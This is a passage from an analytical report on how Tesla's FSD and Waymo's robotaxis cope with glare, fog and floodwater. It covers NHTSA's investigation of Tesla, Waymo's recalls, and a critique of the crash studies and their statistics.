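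The letter also changes which crashes count. In 2024, FSD had to be on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The window now starts 15 seconds before the crash, which excludes crashes where the driver took over earlier than that. NHTSA also added crashes where reduced visibility was identified only in a later assessment. This matters because a system that fails to detect fog won't record it.

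For each version of the perception system since 2020, Tesla must report how long the software takes to recognise an obscured area once the area comes into view. It must also report the delay before any alert, the time from the alert to the system switching off, and any braking or steering in between. If Tesla has these figures, NHTSA can compare them with the time a driver needs to respond.

### The failsafe and its threshold

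Tesla introduced its degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. In its letter, NHTSA names two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA does not explain how they work, but it asks about them as it would about a trained classifier, requesting the size of the training and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the cut-off point, and the counts of correct and false detections. The names suggest that the Ranker is newer. NHTSA has not said whether the Ranker is the update that Tesla began in June 2024.

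A stricter cut-off for warning the driver reduces false alarms but misses more of the minutes when the cameras are impaired. In an invented example, the cameras are seriously impaired in one minute out of every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 minutes it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so about nine warnings in ten are wrong. If a stricter cut-off reduces false alarms to 0.1% but catches only 70% of the impaired minutes, the driver gets 70 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Each warning is then much more likely to be correct, but the system misses 30 impaired minutes instead of five.

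NHTSA seems to suspect that Tesla made this kind of trade-off. It asks Tesla to identify every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility or the unnecessary braking they caused, and to say whether each change led the system to miss more real cases.

In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons for the change and any tests of how it affected drivers. The change may be defensible, because drivers soon learn to ignore a red alert with a chime if it is usually wrong. But drivers will notice a silent yellow message only if they look at the screen. In low sun or thick fog, they may miss it because they are watching the road or because they aren't paying attention to either.

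In both letters, NHTSA asks Tesla to count the visible, audible and "non-driver facing" alerts before each crash. An alert of the last kind may record poor visibility internally without showing the driver anything, in which case the software detected the problem but failed to warn the driver.

Tesla concluded that the update it began developing in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This is a weak claim, because affecting a crash could mean anything from preventing it to sounding an alert slightly earlier. It also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

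### Direct photon counting

On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had made a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to NHTSA's summary of the call.

The name suggests that the neural network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could help because a sensor with 12-bit readings distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit picture has 256. If the conversion is linear, every 16 neighbouring raw levels become one. A truck with a reading of 3,201 against a background of 3,214 would then disappear from the picture but remain in the raw data. Real conversions usually preserve more detail in dark areas than in bright ones, so the loss can be worst where there is glare.

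Using raw readings cannot recover detail that the sensor did not record. If the truck and the sky both saturate their pixels, both have a reading of 4,095 and the truck's outline is lost. Flare inside the lens adds light and noise to the readings before any software processes them. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons will typically vary by about 100 from one exposure to the next because photons arrive at random. A brightness difference of 1% is therefore no larger than the noise in a single pixel, although software can recover some of the difference by comparing many pixels. In fog and dust, part of the light from an object never reaches the camera.

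The method could plausibly reduce glare, but the claim that it eliminates glare is hard to reconcile with how a camera works. NHTSA is more cautious in its letter, asking to what extent the method mitigates or eliminates glare. The agency also asks which hardware and software versions use the method, and whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes. The answer to the last question could be the most informative, because Tesla may still have the video from those cars.

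### "Radar Saves Us" and the case for cameras alone

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021 and short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. The car in the Rimrock crash was a 2021 model, so it may have been built with radar, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying exclusively on cameras.

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. NHTSA wrote that the document appeared "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The agency asked for the related e-mails, test records and safety assessments.

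Judging by the title, Electrek thinks the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss, but the site admits that it doesn't know what is inside. The document could also be a short presentation about a few incidents, or an argument that Tesla's engineers later rejected. NHTSA's interest is better evidence than the title, because its staff have read the document.

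Musk argued for cameras in private messages that Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, published. "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise," he wrote, and he expected cameras alone to be safer than cameras combined with radar. He conceded that a high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its decision. Lambert replied with existing examples and got no answer on that point. Lambert also writes that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

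Musk's argument has some merit, because conventional car radar has trouble telling a stopped truck from a bridge, and a car that brakes for every echo will brake unnecessarily. Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. The next table uses invented figures and assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. In clear air, the camera misses 1% of obstacles and the radar 10%. In glare, the camera misses 50% and the radar still misses 10%. The camera gives one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres and the radar 20.

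| Rule for braking | Obstacles missed in clear air | Obstacles missed in glare | False alarms per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 50% | 1 |
| Either sensor is enough | 0.1% | 5% | 21 |
| Both sensors must agree | 10.9% | 55% | Almost none |

If either the camera or the radar can trigger the brakes, the car misses very few obstacles but brakes far too often when nothing is there, which is what Musk complained about. Requiring both sensors to agree solves that problem but makes the car worse at detecting obstacles than one with no radar. The Model S in the 2016 Williston crash required this agreement for objects it could not classify. Both that car and the Model 3 in the Delray Beach crash had radar and still drove into trailers.

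A better design would rely more on the camera in clear air and more on the radar when the camera is impaired. This again requires the system to detect degradation, which a second sensor makes easier. If the radar tracks a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, one of them is wrong and the system has a reason to warn the driver. A system with only cameras has to detect from the images that they are unreliable. This cross-check is the strongest argument for radar in the present investigation, because it works even if the radar is too coarse to steer by.

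The Tempe crash provides some evidence, because Uber's radar detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's recording. But the crash happened at night, and the camera was not Tesla's.

Lidar would be less useful than radar in this particular case, because it copes well with glare but not with fog or dust.

Researchers have measured gains from combining sensors in bad weather, but on their own vehicles and datasets, not on Teslas. The decisive test would compare FSD with and without a modern radar on the same roads and in the same weather, and Tesla is best placed to run it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change and for comparisons between versions.

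### What drivers hear about bad weather

Drivers using a Level 2 system must decide for themselves whether conditions are suitable for it. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA noted that the drivers in the first four crashes might not have known that this was their responsibility. In its 2026 letter, the agency extended the concern to all nine crashes and quoted 15 public statements, mostly posts by Tesla and Musk on X. Tesla must say whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has.

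Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had said that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked whether he could now text while driving with FSD, Musk answered that this depended on the surrounding traffic. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had already questioned an August 2025 statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" (Topka, 2025).

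A driver who believes that the system works in a whiteout has little reason to take over in ordinary fog, and so depends entirely on the car's warning. These statements therefore make it more dangerous when the system fails to detect degraded visibility, although Tesla's website also carries a footnote telling drivers to supervise actively. The statements are not evidence of what the drivers in the nine crashes had read or believed.

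### Version 15 and Tesla's safety figures

In September 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, promised that the next major release, FSD version 15, would predict hazards earlier, react faster and be significantly better at avoiding collisions. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), version 15 has a much larger neural network and links prediction and control more closely, and Tesla has begun using early version 15 software in some of its robotaxis.

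Elluswamy's post contained no figures or test results. He was replying to an owner whose car had swerved away from a vehicle leaving a parking lot, an incident unrelated to poor visibility. A larger network might interpret a faint outline in fog better, but it would not help with saturated pixels.

The published evidence for FSD's safety is mainly Tesla's own crash figures for earlier versions. Teslarati reports that cars in North America with FSD on travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, which Tesla defines as those in which an air bag deployed. Tesla puts the US average at about 699,000 miles, but critics object that this figure mixes different definitions of a crash and different kinds of driving. Manually driven Teslas with automatic emergency braking and similar aids active went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions. Comparing FSD with these cars is fairer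 and reduces its advantage from roughly sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

Even the fairer comparison is a poor measure of how FSD performs in glare or fog. If 1% of FSD's miles were in poor visibility and its crash rate there were ten times its rate elsewhere, its overall rate would rise by only 9%. The comparison also leaves out crashes that an attentive driver prevented while FSD was on. When drivers switch the system off because of fog, its record improves further, because those miles count as manual driving.

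Tesla claims that in Europe, cars using FSD have had 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, over more than 100 million kilometres in the five countries that have approved the system. It also claims that FSD is 3.5 times safer than manual driving in the Netherlands. These claims also include no separate figure for poor visibility.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by model and driving mode. The agency could use these figures to calculate crash rates for FSD and for Autopilot without relying on Tesla's published averages. It has not asked for mileage by weather, which would be harder to supply if the cars do not reliably detect fog.

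### The answers due in September 2026

Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer the whole letter. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The new deadline of 23 September covered many of the most important subjects, including photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the changes made to reduce false detections. Tesla's answers about the yellow alert, the Vision Failsafe software and the 15 public statements were still due in August.

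Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the engineering analysis as still under way in October 2026. NHTSA's 18-month target for completing it runs until September 2027. Much of what Tesla sends the agency may never become public. When Tesla answered a follow-up question in the summer of 2025, it claimed confidentiality for the entire response, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that no public version was available.

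## Waymo's robotaxis: obstacles they misread, and how they handle bad weather

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs a Level 4 robotaxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. In May 2026 it operated in 10 major cities and provided over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Its cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so they already have the second kind of sensor that Tesla's critics argue FSD needs. They have still driven into a towed pickup, a utility pole, gates, chains and floodwater. The sensors had registered the pickup, the pole and at least one of the floods, so the mistakes came later, in the movement the software predicted, the penalty it assigned to a collision, the map, or the decision to keep going.

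Waymo owns its whole fleet and carries out recalls by changing the software or the operating rules itself, without sending cars to a garage. It usually makes the change before it files the recall report with NHTSA. The number of vehicles in a recall is therefore roughly the size of the driverless fleet at the time, and doesn't measure how often the fault occurred. The table is based on Waymo's recall reports.

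| Report filed | Object | Error | Vehicles | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup on tow, backwards and at an angle | Wrong prediction of its movement | 444 | 2 collisions | New software |
| June 2024 | Wooden utility pole | Low "damage score" and no hard road edge in the map | 672 | 1 collision | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Faulty detection or faulty response | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software |
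| May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | Slowed down but did not stop | 3,791 | 1 car entered floodwater | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy still in development |

### A pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, pulling a backwards-facing pickup that stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A robotaxi coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

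Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's movement incorrectly. The company did not say what path the software predicted. The direction a vehicle points is normally a good clue to where it will go, but here it was misleading. If a pickup is moving at 10 metres per second with its body turned 20 degrees from the lane, software that assumes it will travel along its own axis will predict 3.4 metres of sideways movement every second, about the width of a lane. The software may then predict that the lane is about to clear, when the pickup is actually continuing straight ahead behind the tow truck.

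The sensors could measure that straight movement, just as Uber's sensors in Tempe measured Elaine Herzberg's walk across the road, but both systems still predicted the movement incorrectly.

Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is probably true. The second collision is still worrying because every car in the fleet ran the same software and could make the same mistake within minutes. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. It decided to file a recall only in February, after five discussions with NHTSA.

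### A low score for a utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was driving down an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger. According to The Robot Report, wooden poles lined the alley, standing at road level rather than on a kerb. The car pulled over and hit one at 8 mph.

Under NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four things at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
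- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

The report doesn't define the damage score, but a planner needs something like it to treat a plastic bag differently from a concrete block.

A car can hit an obstacle its sensors detect clearly if its software scores the damage from a collision too low. Suppose, as an invented example, that the planner multiplies the chance of a collision by a damage score and compares the result with a 5-point penalty for stopping in an awkward place. If a pole's damage score is 1,000, even a 1% chance of hitting it scores 10 points, so the car stays away. If the pole's damage score is only 2, a certain collision scores less than the awkward stop, and the planner chooses the collision however sharp its image of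 the pole is.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a critical blog post from the following month, suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the danger came from pulling over into an area that looked safe on the map. It also asks how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing.

The list of conditions may partly explain how the error stayed hidden. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and if the map records that edge, the car can use it to stay clear of the pole whatever the score. Waymo's tests may therefore seldom have depended on the score alone. That is a weak excuse, since poles are common in alleys and the company chose to operate there.

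Waymo corrected both the software and the maps within about two weeks. Either correction alone would have prevented the crash, which required all four conditions.

### Gates, chains and barriers

Eight days before the pole crash, NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24016) of Waymo. It had reports of 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Fortune (2024) divided them into 17 crashes and five possible traffic law violations, with no reported injuries. NHTSA soon identified nine more similar reports.

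The investigation led to the May 2025 recall over roadway barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None of the 16 caused an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them either to how the system detected the object or to how it responded, but doesn't give a count for each cause.

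A chain across a driveway is hard for lidar to detect. If a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart vertically, they are about 5 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so a taut, level chain 2 centimetres thick can lie between two beams and reflect neither. At 10 metres the gap is less than 2 centimetres and the lidar should hit the chain, but by then the car has little room to stop unless it is moving slowly.

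Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report filed under the standing order, describes a December 2024 crash between a Waymo robotaxi and a gate arm in Los Angeles. The robotaxi stopped correctly for the closed arm, which then rose for another vehicle. After that vehicle passed, the robotaxi tried to proceed and hit the arm at 4 mph. It had detected the gate but apparently did not allow for the arm coming down again.

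In another crash, a robotaxi turning right pushed a metal barrier along the street and into a parked postal van. As the car pulled over, still pushing the barrier, it struck two more vans and two passenger cars, according to Platform Aeronaut. As with the Cruise car in San Francisco, pulling over made an earlier collision worse.

Waymo says the software it released on 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting such barriers, but the recall report gives no figures. The whole fleet had the new software by 26 December. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, and the report does not say whether that car had the new software. Waymo filed the recall about six months after the release.

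NHTSA closed its Waymo investigation, PE24016, in July 2025, after 14 months. Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025) summarised the outcome as a finding of no systemic safety violations. That sounds more favourable than the agency's own remark, quoted by EVMagz, that some collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". By the end, NHTSA had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The harm was slight, but gates and parked vehicles are common obstacles, and a car that misjudges them at 4 mph could do more damage at 30 mph.

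### Stopping and then driving on

Some later recalls concern cars that recognised a reason to stop but did not stay stopped for long enough. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on one day in November 2026, once because cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and once because cars entered closed freeway lanes.

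Waymo had faced the problem of closed freeways before. In June, it had recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might drive into a closed construction zone, according to NHTSA (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxis from the state's freeways in November, after incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, and Waymo then stopped using freeways in every state. Lidar can detect a row of cones well, but the software must also work out that the cones close a road the map shows as open.

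### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water swept the car away in San Antonio, but gives the date as 21 April.

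NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the robotaxis "may slow but not stop" for floodwater on faster roads, but leaves the space for the cause blank. One plausible reason is that most water on a road in heavy rain is shallow and a sudden stop on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so slowing down is a sensible compromise for puddles, though inadequate for floods.

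Shallow and deep water are hard to tell apart because the surface hides the depth. To a camera, both can look like a reflection of the sky. With the braking and one-second delay used earlier, a car at 40 mph needs about 45 metres to stop, and more on a slippery road. At that distance, a laser beam from a sensor 2 metres above the ground meets the road at an angle of only 2.5 degrees, so smooth water reflects most of the beam away from the car.

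A detailed map could help a car judge how deep floodwater is. Still water is level, so the edge of a flood shows the height of its surface, and the map shows how far the road dips below that height. If the edge is half a metre above the lowest point of the road, the water there is half a metre deep. This doesn't work if the water is flowing fast or has washed part of the road away. Waymo's recall report does not explain how its software judges depth.

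On the day of the accident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps to keep cars off faster roads at risk of flooding. The recall report describes a smaller operational design domain (the conditions in which the cars may drive), not a better response to water, though news outlets called the change a software update. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report.

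### Atlanta: water before the warning

The restrictions failed within a month. On 20 May 2026, a sudden downpour and blocked drains flooded streets across Atlanta, and an empty robotaxi drove into the water. It stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it, according to Quartz (2026).

Weather limits can keep a car away from a predicted flood, but they don't help once the car has reached floodwater. Waymo said the Atlanta roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning, watch or advisory. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the car also got stuck before the company's own triggers for restricting service took effect.

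A passenger's account suggests that detection was also at fault. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, got stuck three times on a trip that took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes, according to the newspaper's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Her car first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park, where a Waymo agent had to reverse it out. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stood there for several minutes. Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, although the water was shallower on the left and other cars were getting through more easily there.

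The San Antonio car slowed down for the water, but Knudsen says hers did not, at least the second time. As a passenger, she couldn't know what the software had detected. If she is right that the car didn't slow down, its software either missed the water or classified it as harmless, and a stricter rule for stopping at detected floods would not have helped.

Waymo told the newspaper that weather-service alerts were only one input to its monitoring. It did not answer a question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

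Waymo suspended service in several cities after the storm. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* lists Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, while Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) counts six. Waymo stopped service in Dallas and Houston because of a forecast, and in Atlanta and San Antonio after losing a car to the water.

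### What a stopped robotaxi costs

A robotaxi can avoid driving into water by stopping in front of it, but it may then block traffic, as one did on North Lamar in Austin in early May. Witnesses told FOX 7 Austin that drivers in the next lane got through without difficulty.

San Francisco had the same problem on a larger scale on 18 November 2026, when 2.31 inches (59 mm) of rain fell downtown. At about 10:20 a.m., water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a robotaxi stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes still passable. Another robotaxi pulled over about 10 times during a trip that had already lasted an hour and a half, and its passenger said he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

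Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road before the storm. Cars were already stuck when the company suspended service shortly after 11 a.m., and the city's mayor counted at least five. Remote operators needed half an hour to move one car into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026).

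A robotaxi that blocks a lane of a busy street for half an hour causes long delays. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use two lanes that can each carry 700. If a robotaxi blocks one lane, the queue grows by 500 vehicles an hour. After 30 minutes, 250 vehicles are waiting, and once the lane reopens the queue takes another 75 minutes to clear. Drivers lose about 220 hours in total. If the robotaxi moves after five minutes, they lose about six. Blocking the lane for six times as long causes 36 times as much delay, because the number of vehicles waiting and the time the queue lasts both grow with the duration of the blockage.

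These invented figures leave out detours and traffic lights, but they show why fast remote help matters so much. Help is slowest when many cars need it at once. Flooded roads across a city can stop dozens of robotaxis within minutes, because they all run the same software and depend on the same support centre.

On 20 December 2025, with no bad weather, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car by hand, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at only about 1,000 cars, so the SFCTA figure may count some cars more than once. Axios also relays reports of robotaxis blocking emergency vehicles. In a flood, delaying a fire engine by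 a few minutes could do more harm than the collision the car stopped to avoid.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's approach had worked in smaller outages. Waymo promised an update that would give cars information about a power cut and let them "navigate more decisively". That is reasonable at a dark traffic light, where a car can see the other traffic and take its turn. But acting decisively in front of a flood was the mistake in San Antonio, and a car needs to know how deep the water is before it can safely be more decisive there.

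A robotaxi that can't judge the water on Oak Street could also avoid blocking traffic by turning round, leaving the shallowest lane free or waiting in a side street. Each option requires it to consider the traffic behind it as well as the hazard in front.

### Slowing down or stopping in fog and dust

A robotaxi has more options in poor visibility than in deep water, because it can often continue safely at a lower speed. The 48 mph limit worked out earlier applies when a car can recognise an obstacle from 60 metres away. If fog or dust cuts that distance to 25 metres, the safe speed falls to about 28 mph, and at 10 metres it is about 15 mph.

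A robotaxi's safe speed depends on what its cameras, lidar and radar can still recognise together, and the car has to measure that as it drives. Because there is no driver to warn, the car must detect sensor degradation well enough to set its own speed.

Stopping in a traffic lane is the worst choice in dense fog. A human driver travelling at 45 mph who first sees the stopped car from 40 metres away and takes 2.5 seconds to react will hit it before braking. Pulling off the road is much safer, but the car must find a clear space with sensors impaired by the fog. Knudsen's car in Atlanta tried to pull off the road and drove into the flooded car park.

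### Heavy rain and snow

Waymo now handles severe rain largely by keeping its cars off the road. During the week after the December 2025 power cut, it paused its San Francisco service because of an official flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. On 23 November 2026, five days after its cars had blocked the city's streets, it suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. The company wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

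This policy is sound as long as the forecast is right. It also means that, as with FSD, a good overall crash record is weak evidence of how the cars handle the worst weather. The Atlanta and San Francisco floods are more direct evidence, and the cars performed poorly in both. Human drivers had trouble too. Floodwater submerged several ordinary cars in Atlanta, and San Francisco's fire department rescued two people from theirs. A fair comparison would need a count of how many human drivers and robotaxis passed through the same flooded streets, and no one has published one.

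Waymo makes more limited claims about driving in snow. It opened its Denver service in September 2026, but in late November it was still testing its cars in snow and other winter conditions. Snow covers the lane markings and road edges that a car compares with its map. Falling flakes add false points to the lidar data, and slush can block a sensor.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's new Ojai robotaxis are built to perform better in adverse conditions, but gives no test results. The hardware may well be better at detecting objects through snow. Evidence is also needed about the software's decisions, because in the incidents with the pole in Phoenix and the flood in San Antonio, the car had already detected the hazard.

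## How often it happens: crash records and track tests

The crashes and recalls so far show that glare, fog and floodwater can make a driving system fail, but not how often this happens. Calculating a crash rate for fog would require the number of miles driven in fog, which nobody has published. Researchers have tried to compare crash risks without mileage data, and the best-known study found that automated vehicles do much worse than human drivers at dawn and dusk.

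### The California study

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) uses records of 2,100 crashes from California's Department of Motor Vehicles and NHTSA. Of these, 1,099 involved vehicles with an ADS and 1,001 involved Level 2 cars. For comparison, it uses about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles from California's police records.

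Their main analysis uses only 548 of the ADS crashes, all in California. They matched each one with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same place, or a similar place within five miles, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day. This matching is meant to cancel out differences in where and when the two groups drive. They then used a statistical model to compare each ADS crash with its five matches and estimate the effect of each circumstance while holding the others fixed.

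| Circumstance | Odds ratio, ADS against human | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end crash | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Driving straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.50 |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that ADS vehicles are generally safer than human drivers in similar situations, except when turning and at dawn and dusk. They suggest that cameras may adapt too slowly to changing light and that low sun creates confusing shadows and reflections. These explanations are plausible, but they can't be tested with crash reports, which contain no sensor recordings.

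An odds ratio is easy to misread. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk are the number of crashes at those times divided by the number at all other times. In an invented example, human drivers and an automated fleet cover the same distance on the same roads at the same hours.

| | Crashes at dawn or dusk | Crashes at other times | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5 | 95 | 0.053 |
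| Automated fleet | 5 | 19 | 0.263 |

The odds ratio is 0.263 divided by 0.053, or about 5. The automated fleet had as many crashes at dusk as the human drivers. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are higher for the automated fleet only because it had four-fifths fewer crashes at other times.

The California figure has the same ambiguity. A medical case-control study compares ill people with healthy ones, but every vehicle in this sample had crashed, so the study compares the mix of crashes in each group, not the risk of crashing. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge this in their methods section, calling a direct comparison "not viable" because the two groups' exposure is so unequal. In their abstract, they write much less carefully that ADS crashes "occur more frequently" at dawn and dusk.

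### Fourteen crashes

A more basic problem with the figure is that the raw data show the opposite pattern. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding report that 2.55% of the 548 ADS crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89% of all the human-driven crashes. Those shares give an odds ratio of about 0.5.

Matching and adjustment can reverse a raw comparison, so this doesn't prove an error. But matching alone could produce a ratio of 5.25 only if about 0.5% of the matched human crashes happened at dawn or dusk, a tenth of the share among human crashes in general. The supplement doesn't give the share for the matched crashes.

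The matching also makes the dusk comparison odd. Crashes at the same place and time of day differ in light mainly because they happened in different seasons. In San Francisco, 5:15 p.m. is dusk in mid-December and broad daylight in June. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not list month among the variables they matched, so if a company did more of its testing in winter, its cars would have more dusk crashes at that hour even if the light had no effect on them.

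The model also adjusts for crash type and injury severity. Poor light can affect both, so adjusting for them may remove part of its effect or distort it.

The full ADS data also include crashes in which a human was driving the test vehicle. Of the 67 rear-end crashes in which an ADS vehicle hit a human-driven one, 72% happened while the ADS vehicle was in manual mode. The paper doesn't describe removing manual-mode crashes before the matching.

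The two groups also follow different reporting rules. California required companies testing automated vehicles to report crashes with any damage at all, while a human driver's minor bump often goes unreported to the police. According to the supplement, automated vehicles in California had 67 reported crashes in 2.64 million miles in 2019, or 25 per million. Human drivers had 0.53 per million, but that count includes only crashes with a death or an injury. (The supplement prints the human rate as 0.05, but its own totals give 0.53.) The rates therefore don't show that test cars were almost 50 times as dangerous. The reporting gap also affects the results for dusk if the minor crashes missing from police records happen mostly in full daylight or mostly outside it.

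The favourable result for rain is no more reliable. It is based on about 16 ADS crashes, and the share of crashes in the rain would also be low if companies kept their test cars off wet roads. About five ADS crashes happened in fog.

Darkness is not among the 11 factors that were significant in the model, so *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds* (Hope, 2024) overstates the result by describing it as a problem with low light.

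A later preprint suggests that such results depend heavily on definitions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of driverless and human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. This seems to contradict the California finding on turning, but Jang warns that the two studies address different questions. Jang did not compare light or weather, so the dusk result still has no independent replication. The dusk result is a reason to look at low sun more closely, but it is poor evidence that automated vehicles are five times as likely to crash in it.

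### Waymo's crash rates, mostly in fair weather

Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human at the wheel, so researchers can calculate crash rates for its fleet. The most independent calculation comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports one by one and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

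Teoh and colleagues also sorted the crashes by light and road surface. The table shows their figures alongside those from California and from *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study of injury severity that used 1,477 ADS crashes.

| Crashes | Number | In the dark | At dawn or dusk | In rain or on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS, California (Abdel-Aty and Ding) | 548 | 22% | 2.6% | 2.9% (rain) |
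| Human drivers, California (Abdel-Aty and Ding) | 35,133 | 28% | 4.9% | 5.2% (rain) |
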